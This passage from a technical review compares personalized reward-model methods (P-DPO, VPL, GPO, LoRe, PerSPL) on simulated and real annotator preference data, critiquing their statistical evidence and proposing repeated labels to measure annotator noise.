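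The simulated workers who always preferred short summaries did much better with P-DPO, at about 94%, although they too were outnumbered. Their preference was the exact reverse of the majority's, so both groups needed the same feature, length, with opposite signs. User 8's reward model, by contrast, may respond to qualities that matter little to the other seven. If so, the network has to learn features for one user from an eighth of the labels, while the generic term, which is half of the loss in Li and colleagues' settings, trains it to fit the pooled choices.

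GPO did best for user 8, but it scored 46% and 49% for users 2 and 7. VPL's eight figures match the shared model's to two decimals. Two separately trained networks are very unlikely to match that closely, even if VPL had collapsed, so one of the rows is probably a copying error.

### New users with 30 to 300 pairs

Dong and colleagues then gave the methods 30, 100 or 300 labelled pairs from new Personal-LLM users. GPO got 83% right with 30 pairs and 85% with 100 or 300, as good as separate models trained on the full data. The shared model got 74% without adaptation. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%, and fine-tuning the shared model on the new user's pairs lowered its accuracy to between 71% and 73%.

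GPO has an advantage because its extra network is trained to predict a person's next choice from a few of their comparisons, which is the same task it performs for a new user. This technique is called meta-learning. Fine-tuning a shared model instead starts from weights that were not trained to adapt to new users.

The result provides little evidence about user vectors, because the comparison included no method that uses them. Dong and colleagues left out P-RM on the grounds that it doesn't inherently support new users, and they didn't try fitting a new user's vector with the network frozen. They also left out VPL, although its encoder is designed for new users. GPO's success may also depend on the data, since on P-SOUPS it performed at chance even for known users.

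### Losses on safety and reasoning

Training a reward model on personal preferences could make it worse at judgments that don't depend on taste. Dong and colleagues tested this with RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs where one answer is better for reasons such as safety or correct reasoning. They started with a reward model that already did well on RewardBench and trained it on each dataset. The table shows its RewardBench accuracy in percent before and after training on P-SOUPS.

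| Model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| One model per user | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| Id as text | 70 | 54 | 74 |
| Shared | 70 | 58 | 65 |

Dong and colleagues call the loss a "personalization tax" and put it at up to 20%. With a separate model for each user, scores fell by 20 points in chat, 10 in safety and 7 in reasoning. None of these models had a user vector. Dong and colleagues didn't run P-RM or VPL on RewardBench, so this experiment doesn't show how large the tax is for those methods.

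The name is also questionable, because the shared model lost more on every test than separate models for each user did. On Personal-LLM, the shared model lost 9 points on both safety and reasoning, while the separate models lost 4 on safety and 1 on reasoning. On TL;DR, the separate models lost nothing on either. The losses seem to come from training on labels that contradict one another or reward things like unfriendliness, one of the P-SOUPS styles. A model with user vectors trains its shared network on the same conflicting labels, but the vectors let it account for some of the conflict, so its loss could be closer to that of the shared model or that of the separate models.

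### Reruns on simulated users in 2026

Several groups have since run the same methods on Personal-LLM. The table shows accuracy in percent. Where a study reports known and new users separately, the figures are for known users. LoRe gives each user non-negative weights on shared reward directions.

| Study | Shared | VPL | GPO | LoRe | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 74 | 74 | 81 | Not tested | 88, P-RM |
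| Lee and colleagues | 94.8 | 91.7 | Not tested | 92.7 | 96.8, their own |
| *PerSPL* | 88.8 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 94.6 | 95.7, its own |
| Wang and colleagues | 48.8 | 50.1 | 50.3 | Not tested | 61.3, their own |

The shared model's accuracy ranges from 49% to 95% on nominally the same dataset because each group built its population of users differently. *PerSPL* describes a version with ten reward models instead of eight. Each simulated user is a random mixture of the ten, and a diversity setting controls how unequal the weights are. Lee and colleagues used the same scheme. The shared model performed at chance in the test by Wang and colleagues, so they probably used pairs on which the users split about evenly.

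Lee and colleagues varied only the diversity setting, which makes theirs the cleanest test of how disagreement affects the gain. As diversity increased, the shared model's accuracy over known and new users fell from 94.7% to 91.1% to 90.4%, and their method's lead over it grew from 1.9 to 4.0 to 4.9 percentage points. Even the most diverse population agreed enough for one shared model to predict about nine choices in ten.

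VPL was three to four points below the shared model at every setting, so more disagreement didn't help it. For the method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, greater diversity mainly hurt accuracy for new users, which fell from 90.4% in the most uniform population to 81.1% in the most diverse. Accuracy for known users barely changed, from 94.3% to 94.4%.

At the same diversity setting, LoRe lost to the shared model by two points in one rerun and beat it by almost six in another. The reruns used different base models. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a whole language model with 0.6 billion weights, while *PerSPL* trained small layers on frozen embeddings from a reward model with eight billion. The shared model in *PerSPL* was weaker, and its score varied by about three points between runs. VPL nearly tied with it, but the comparison isn't fair because VPL used the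 much smaller GPT-2 while the shared model used the embeddings.

On the evenly split pairs, VPL, GPO and Kim and Kim's method all stayed within half a point of chance with both of the small language models that Wang and colleagues tried. The two methods that did best with both models adapt weights to each user. One is Wang and colleagues' own method, which writes a user's labels into the network. The other, from *One Adapts to Any* (2026), reached 57% to 58%. It gives each user weights on a few shared reward functions and meta-learns the starting weights w_0. Each training round uses a small part of a user's labels to move the weights one gradient step from w_0, measures the loss on that user's remaining labels, and adjusts w_0 and the reward functions to reduce that loss.

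*PerSPL* also built simulated users from HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated user weights the five ratings differently. On known users, VPL scored 59.6%, the shared model 63.0%, LoRe 69.6% and *PerSPL* 71.6%.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) constructed the preferences directly in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took questions that real people had asked, along with lists of what each person wanted covered, and had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, write one answer that met the list and one that avoided it. Each person has only one question, so they had to adapt the personalized methods. Across the three subject areas, VPL scored 58% to 67%, GPO 59% to 68%, and a shared model trained on the same data 58% to 61%.

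An off-the-shelf reward model with no information about the person scored between 67% and 72%, matching or beating VPL. This is possible because the answers differ in general quality as well as in how well they suit personal taste. Human raters gave the rejected answers about 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chosen ones about 4.9, so many pairs have an answer that most people would prefer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that personal requirements partly overlap with general ones. Their test therefore measures how well a model recognises thorough answers more than how well it handles people who want opposite things.

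None of the four 2026 comparisons included P-RM. Its lead on simulated users rests on the study by Dong and colleagues alone.

### What simulated users build in

Simulated users follow their rule every time, but real people don't, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. By the formula m(2c − 1), the maximum gain in an evenly split population falls from 50 points to 30 when people follow their taste only 80% of the time.

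Inconsistent labels also make tastes harder to learn. When *PerSPL* trained on Personal-LLM with a fifth of the labels flipped at random, its accuracy was 84.7%, against 95.6% with clean labels in the main experiment. The paper cautions against comparing the two figures directly. But 84.7% is more than the roughly 80% a model could reach if a fifth of the test labels were also flipped, so the test labels were presumably clean, and much of the drop must come from the flipped training labels. Even with those flipped labels, *PerSPL* gained about three points from its additional unlabelled answers.

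On HelpSteer2, the same paper compared its method with the one from *One Adapts to Any* as more labels were flipped. The paper's method had its largest lead, 6.7 points, when half the labels were flipped. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about users' preferences, so a lead at that point can't come from modeling the users better.

Datasets that give users opposite preferences by design make personalization look both more necessary and easier. A shared model does no better than chance on them, and a single feature can serve every user if its sign differs between users. User 8 is more like real dissenters, who may care about something the majority ignores. For user 8, a shared network with a user vector closed only about 60% of the gap between the shared model and a separate model.

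The simulated studies also use unusually many labels per user. P-RM overtook separate models on P-SOUPS somewhere between 170 and 1,700 labels per profile, and its best results used more than 8,000. These studies don't show whether the gain holds for a user who has labelled only twenty pairs.

Some of the findings don't depend on these assumptions. The Bradley–Terry loss implies that a shared model fails people who consistently disagree with the majority, and simulation only makes the failure easy to see. The P-SOUPS results show that a network can learn opposed preferences through user vectors when labels are plentiful, and that writing a user id into the prompt isn't an adequate substitute. Measuring disagreement before training is also sound advice for any dataset, provided that repeated questions separate consistent disagreement from noise.

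The ranking of the methods is much less certain. GPO performed at chance on P-SOUPS but was the best method for new users on Personal-LLM, and how LoRe compared with a shared model depended on the base model.

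## Results with larger groups of real annotators

Real annotators supply an id and a limited number of choices, some of them careless, whereas simulated users follow a rule without error and can label as many pairs as researchers want. In chatbot data, real annotators also usually write their own prompts, so two people rarely judge the same pair of answers. The model then has to use choices about different subjects to infer that two people differ.

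### Three collections of real choices

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 participants from 75 countries, with an emphasis on values and controversial opinions. At each turn several models answer, and the participant rates every answer on a 100-point scale and continues with the best one. Participants also describe themselves and what they want from an AI. A turn with four answers yields six preference pairs, but the pairs aren't independent evidence, since one outstanding answer is preferred in three of them.

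In Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a message, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The public release has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 per user. Community Alignment, the survey on which LoRe overfitted, had 15,000 participants in five countries, some of whom made hundreds of comparisons.

Every study filters these collections before using them, and the filters largely decide how many labels each person has.

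| Data | Study | People | Labelled pairs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Ryan and colleagues | 723 | Median 22 |
| Chatbot Arena | Ryan and colleagues | 131 | Median 7 |
| Chatbot Arena | *PerSPL* | 38 | 25 for seen users, 12 for unseen |
| Reddit TL;DR | *PerSPL* | 40 | 100 or 150 for seen users, 50 for unseen |
| Community Alignment | *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* | 200 | Median 225 |

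Only 38 Chatbot Arena users, about 0.3% of those in the public release, had the 25 training comparisons that *PerSPL* required. What a model learns about them may not hold for users who vote only a few times.

### P-DPO on PRISM

In the earliest of these tests, Li and colleagues used P-DPO to tune a language model, Llama 3 8B, on PRISM instead of a reward model. They compared its answers with those of a shared DPO model. Both models received the participants' descriptions of themselves as text, so the comparison measures what the learned user vectors add to that text. GPT-4o chose between the two models' answers to 76 prompts from 20 people, half of whom were in the training data. Li and colleagues counted each tie as a win for both models.

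| Comparison | Individual vectors | 10 clusters | 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the shared model, share of 76 samples (%) | 64.47 | 61.84 | 65.79 |
| Against the shared model, share of 20 users (%) | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| Against the answer the participant had chosen, share of 76 samples (%) | 60.52 | 61.84 | 60.52 |

The win rates in the first row correspond to 49, 47 and 50 wins out of 76 samples. Li and colleagues conclude that the cluster-based model performs best, but the results for 100 clusters and individual vectors differ by only one sample. A win rate of 64.47% on 76 independent samples has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 75%.

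The true uncertainty is larger because the samples come from only 20 people, nearly four each, and one person's samples probably resemble each other. Individual vectors won for 12 of the 20 users, and a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses a quarter of the time. Counting ties as wins also raises every win rate. Individual vectors lost 27 samples, and the other 49 include any ties. If 10 of those were ties, the real score was 39 wins to 27 losses, which is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, compared with 2.5 for 49 to 27.

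Another problem is that half of the users were unseen. P-DPO gives unseen users the generic vector, so it had no more information about them than the shared model did. If the advantage came from personal vectors, it should be concentrated among the seen users, but Li and colleagues don't report the two groups separately. In their earlier ten-worker reward model, accuracy rose as much for unseen workers as for the workers with vectors.

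They also trained a version with ten clusters and no text about the participants. On the same 20 people it scored 51.32%, with 39 wins and ties against 37 losses, which is about even. On a new sample of 70 people and 256 turns it scored 65.38%, and it won for 51 of the 70 people. The standard error on the new sample is about 3 points, so this result clearly exceeds sampling noise. But the same model's score changed by 14 points between the two samples, so all the results in the table above may also depend heavily on which people were sampled.

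The judge in all of these comparisons is a model. It was given the participant's demographic details, stated preferences, feedback on the conversation and choices in other turns, and asked to pick as that person would. The participants never read the new answers. Li and colleagues report no test of the judge on pairs where PRISM records the participant's real choice. Ryan and colleagues provide a rough substitute: they gave the smaller GPT-4o-mini a written persona and examples, both derived from a PRISM participant's own choices, and it predicted that participant's other choices 58.9% of the time. Their test pairs are harder than average, so GPT-4o may well do better on ordinary ones.

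Random errors by the judge would pull the measured win rate toward 50% and hide part of a real advantage. A systematic bias, such as one toward longer or friendlier answers, could push the rate either way. It is a little suspicious that GPT-4o chose the answers of an eight-billion-parameter model over those participants had picked themselves, often from stronger models.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* used human judges, and answers adapted to real users won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers. Any change that most people like would raise that win rate, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of personal weights.

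### Encoders against a shared reward model

A reward model can be tested without a judge by checking its predictions against people's recorded choices. Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench for this purpose. They kept people with at least five labelled pairs, used GPT-4o-mini to select prompts on which tastes might matter, and kept only the pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. The last step removes pairs with an obviously better answer, which any competent model would get right.

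This comparison covers three personalized methods, tested on people who weren't in the training set. Each method received some of a person's preference pairs and predicted that person's choices on others. VPL and GPO process the given pairs with a trained network. PAL places each person between a few learned prototypes (two here) and scores an answer by its inner product with that position. The shared model is an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The table gives accuracy in percent for two sizes of Llama.

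| Model | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 69.0 | 68.3 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 54.2 |
| GPO | 53.9 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 56.5 |

All three methods did worse than the shared model in every comparison. VPL trails it by 12 to 13 points on Chatbot Arena and by 3 to 6 points on PRISM. These gaps exceed the noise, since the 95% intervals for both models are about ±5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.7 points on PRISM.

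These results don't show that using information about the person hurts performance, however, because the models were trained on different data. The shared model needs no past choices from a person, so Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered collections, with 23,025 training examples for Chatbot Arena and 43,532 for PRISM. The personalized methods apparently had only the filtered data, which has 23 people in its training portion for Chatbot Arena and 280 for PRISM. An encoder has to learn what kinds of people exist, and 23 people are hardly enough for that. Training a shared model on only the filtered data would have separated the effect of personalization from the effect of the training data.

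The table shows that ordinary training on all the labels is hard to beat when a service has many labels from many people. Ryan and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend fine-tuning a shared model first if such data exist. They also added written personas to the shared reward model's input, with and without example choices. This helped slightly in three of six configurations, but every gain was within the confidence intervals. Their method helped a language model acting as judge without further training, raising the 70-billion-weight Llama from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena, but the shared reward model of the same size reached 71.5%.

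### One question per person

Personalized RewardBench, a similarly named benchmark by Ma and colleagues, has even less data per person. It contains 2,830 questions from real people, one for each person. A lookup table can't be tested on it, because each person's only comparison would have to be used both to fit their vector and to check it. It also can't be used to compare seen and unseen users. The labels are derived from a list of what each person wanted covered, not from a choice that person made.

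The adapted VPL beat the shared model by 9.8 points on lifestyle questions and 6.1 on society and culture, and lost by 1.1 on arts and entertainment. With roughly 770 to 1,070 questions per subject, these differences have standard errors of 2 to 2.5 points, so the two gains are larger than the noise, but the loss could be noise. GPO's results are close to VPL's. PAL scored between 49% and 51%, which is chance level.

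The two gains are real differences between trained models, but the benchmark can't connect them to a stable trait of any person. That would require testing whether a vector inferred from one question is useful on a second question from the same person. VPL may just have become better at recognising thorough answers.

### Gains on summaries and chatbot votes

*PerSPL*, published in October 2026, shows the clearest gains over a shared model on real annotators' choices. It uses LoRe's design, in which users share a set of reward directions and each user has their own weights, and adds answers that have no preference labels for that user.

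To learn from such an answer, the program has to decide whether the user would like it, and the Bradley–Terry loss gives it no yardstick. Suppose a user's chosen and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Both choices are predicted correctly, yet the rejected answer on the first prompt scores far above the chosen one on the second. No single threshold separates liked from disliked answers. *PerSPL* therefore penalizes the square of each pair's average score, which moves both pairs toward 0.5 and −0.5. Training then proceeds in rounds:

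1. The program trains the model on the labelled pairs with this penalty.
2. For each user it fits a rising curve from an answer's score to the probability that an answer with that score was one the user chose.
3. It scores answers from the common pool. On the real datasets it marks an answer as liked if the curve gives more than 0.8, as disliked if it gives less than 0.2, and skips the rest.
4. It trains a new model from scratch on the labelled pairs and the marked answers together, and repeats steps 2 to 4.

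For an unseen user, the program keeps the shared directions and fits only that user's weights. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The summary results use 150 labels per seen user.

| Model | TL;DR, seen | TL;DR, unseen | Chatbot Arena, seen | Chatbot Arena, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 64.5 | 64.6 | 80.3 | 76.9 |
| Shared, fine-tuned | 64.4 | 65.2 | 80.3 | 78.1 |
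| VPL | 57.6 | 57.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| LoRe | 65.2 | 67.7 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| *PerSPL* | 70.9 | 70.3 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

*PerSPL* beats the fine-tuned shared model on summaries by 6.5 points for seen users and 5.1 for unseen users, and on Chatbot Arena by 2.7 and 2.9 points, respectively. The gain on summaries is over three times its standard error across runs, and slightly larger than the four points that P-RM gained over a shared model in Dong and colleagues' test on five TL;DR workers. VPL again ran on the much smaller GPT-2, so its low scores are weak evidence against it.

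The Chatbot Arena gain is less certain. *PerSPL* beats LoRe, the best of the other methods there, by 1.7 points for seen users (published interval 0.1 to 3.5) and 2.7 points for unseen users (1.1 to 4.3). These intervals cover variation between runs, which all use the same 38 people and 571 test comparisons. The average gain over the shared model is 2.8 points, or about 16 comparisons. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of the test comparisons, that gain would be about two standard errors.

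It is unclear whether the gains come from knowing the user. On both datasets, *PerSPL* used two shared directions with weights that add up to 1. This leaves one free number per user, which sets the user's position on a line between two reward functions. That number could matter a lot if users really differ along the line, but the experiments never compare this with giving everyone the same position.

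Other figures suggest that much of the gain did not come from the unlabelled answers and the penalty. Without them, the *PerSPL* model still scored 69.0% on seen TL;DR users. LoRe, which has the same design and embeddings, scored 65.2%, so other differences in how the two were trained account for almost four points. Adding unlabelled answers with the penalty raised the score by 1.8 points for seen users and did not improve it for unseen ones. Adding them without the penalty lowered the score for seen users by 6.5 points.

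The fine-tuned shared model was no better than the pretrained reward model it was meant to improve. Its accuracy on seen users varied by 3.5 points between runs, which is a lot for a small layer on fixed embeddings. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a badly trained shared model.

### Separating the shared part from the personal part

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (November 2026) includes a test that *PerSPL* lacks, which sets every user's offset to zero. On Community Alignment, the full model beat the pretrained reward model by 3.0 points, with a spread of 0.4, but removing the offsets made almost no difference. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from a better shared direction, though comparing only the full and pretrained models could have made it look like a benefit of personalization.

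For unseen users, the researchers froze all shared parameters and fitted an offset for each of 60 people. The pretrained model correctly predicted 63.8% of their choices.

| Pairs from each new user | Shared direction only (%) | With a personal offset (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

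The personal offset never helped. The drops in performance were about as large as their spread over three runs, so the offset probably made no difference, apart from some overfitting when there were few labels. On PRISM, where personal directions had also not helped, the shared direction correctly predicted 63.3% of held-out choices, compared with 59.0% for the pretrained model.

Li and colleagues split their simulated workers by preferred answer length, but length is nearly useless for predicting these real annotators' choices. Always picking the answer with more words was right on 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment. Perhaps hardly anyone there chooses by length, or perhaps those who prefer long answers and those who prefer short ones balance out. In the second case, the personal offsets should have captured the split, provided that the embeddings record length.

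The researchers acknowledge that the null result has limits. The embeddings come from one frozen reward model trained to predict preferences in general, and Barreto and colleagues' simulations showed that such features can be poor at capturing how people differ. The planted preferences that the method recovered were strong and split users into two opposed groups. A real taste might be weaker or apply only to certain subjects. Even with synthetic users whose tastes differed by design, the method matched only about half of them to their own direction.

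The same study found a formatting error that had greatly inflated the apparent benefit of personalization on real data. LoRe's released data preparation code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so the rejected answers reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. The model could therefore tell the two apart by their formatting alone. Held-out accuracy was about 98% because the test pairs had the same flaw. With both answers in the same format, it fell to about 59%, the same level as the pretrained model. LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the flaw had affected their published figures. The LoRe results in *PerSPL* may not be affected, since *PerSPL* supplied its own stored embeddings to every method that used frozen features.

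### What a person would choose the second time

Most of these reward models predict 58% to 71% of real choices correctly, apart from those tested on Chatbot Arena votes with the ties removed. Personalization could not close all of the remaining gap of 30 to 40 points, because some of it is annotator error that no model could predict. Showing a person the same pair twice would measure this error, but none of the evaluations above reports such repeats.

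Two imaginary groups show why the repeats matter. In both, 70% of the labels on a pair favour the long summary.

| Group | Two different people agree | One person agrees with their earlier choice | Best accuracy without the user | Best accuracy with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always pick the long summary, 30% always the short one | 0.58 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Everyone picks the long summary 70% of the time | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

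With one label per person on that pair, the two groups produce identical data, even though a user vector could add 30 points in the first group and nothing in the second. Only the third column distinguishes them. In general, if p is the probability that a person picks the first answer of a pair, the rate at which people agree with themselves minus the rate at which they agree with each other is twice the variance of p across people. When that difference is zero, people's preferences on the pair don't differ, so a user vector has nothing to learn from it.

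Repeats also put bounds on the best possible accuracy. Suppose people repeat their choice a fraction a of the time, and answer independently on each occasion. Then a model that knew every person perfectly would be right at least a of the time, and at most

½ (1 + √(2a − 1)).

If annotators repeat their own choices 75% of the time (a = 0.75), the ceiling on accuracy lies between 75% and 85%. It is 75% if they are certain about half of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, and 85% if they are equally unsure about all of them. The value 0.75 is only a guess for preferences over answers, because the earlier finding that annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time comes from other language tasks. If it held for the TL;DR workers, the best models, at about 71%, could gain between 4 and 14 points, and part of that gain would come from judging summaries better regardless of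 who reads them.

Without repeated labels from the same person on the same pair, a gain from user vectors is easier to interpret than the lack of one. If a user vector predicts choices on held-out pairs better than an equally well-trained shared model, that is a sign of stable taste, since random errors on one set of pairs can't predict choices on another. If there is no gain, people may mostly agree, their disagreements may be noise, the features may miss what divides them, or there may be too few labels. Ratings help a little in identifying noisy choices. Ryan and colleagues dropped PRISM pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10 points, sensibly assuming that many of those choices could have gone the other way.

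Collecting repeats wouldn't be expensive. If 500 participants each judged five of their earlier pairs again, the estimate of a would have a standard error of about one point. The second showing should come late enough that people don't remember their first choice, and it should reverse the order of the two answers so that a habit of picking the one on the left isn't mistaken for a preference.
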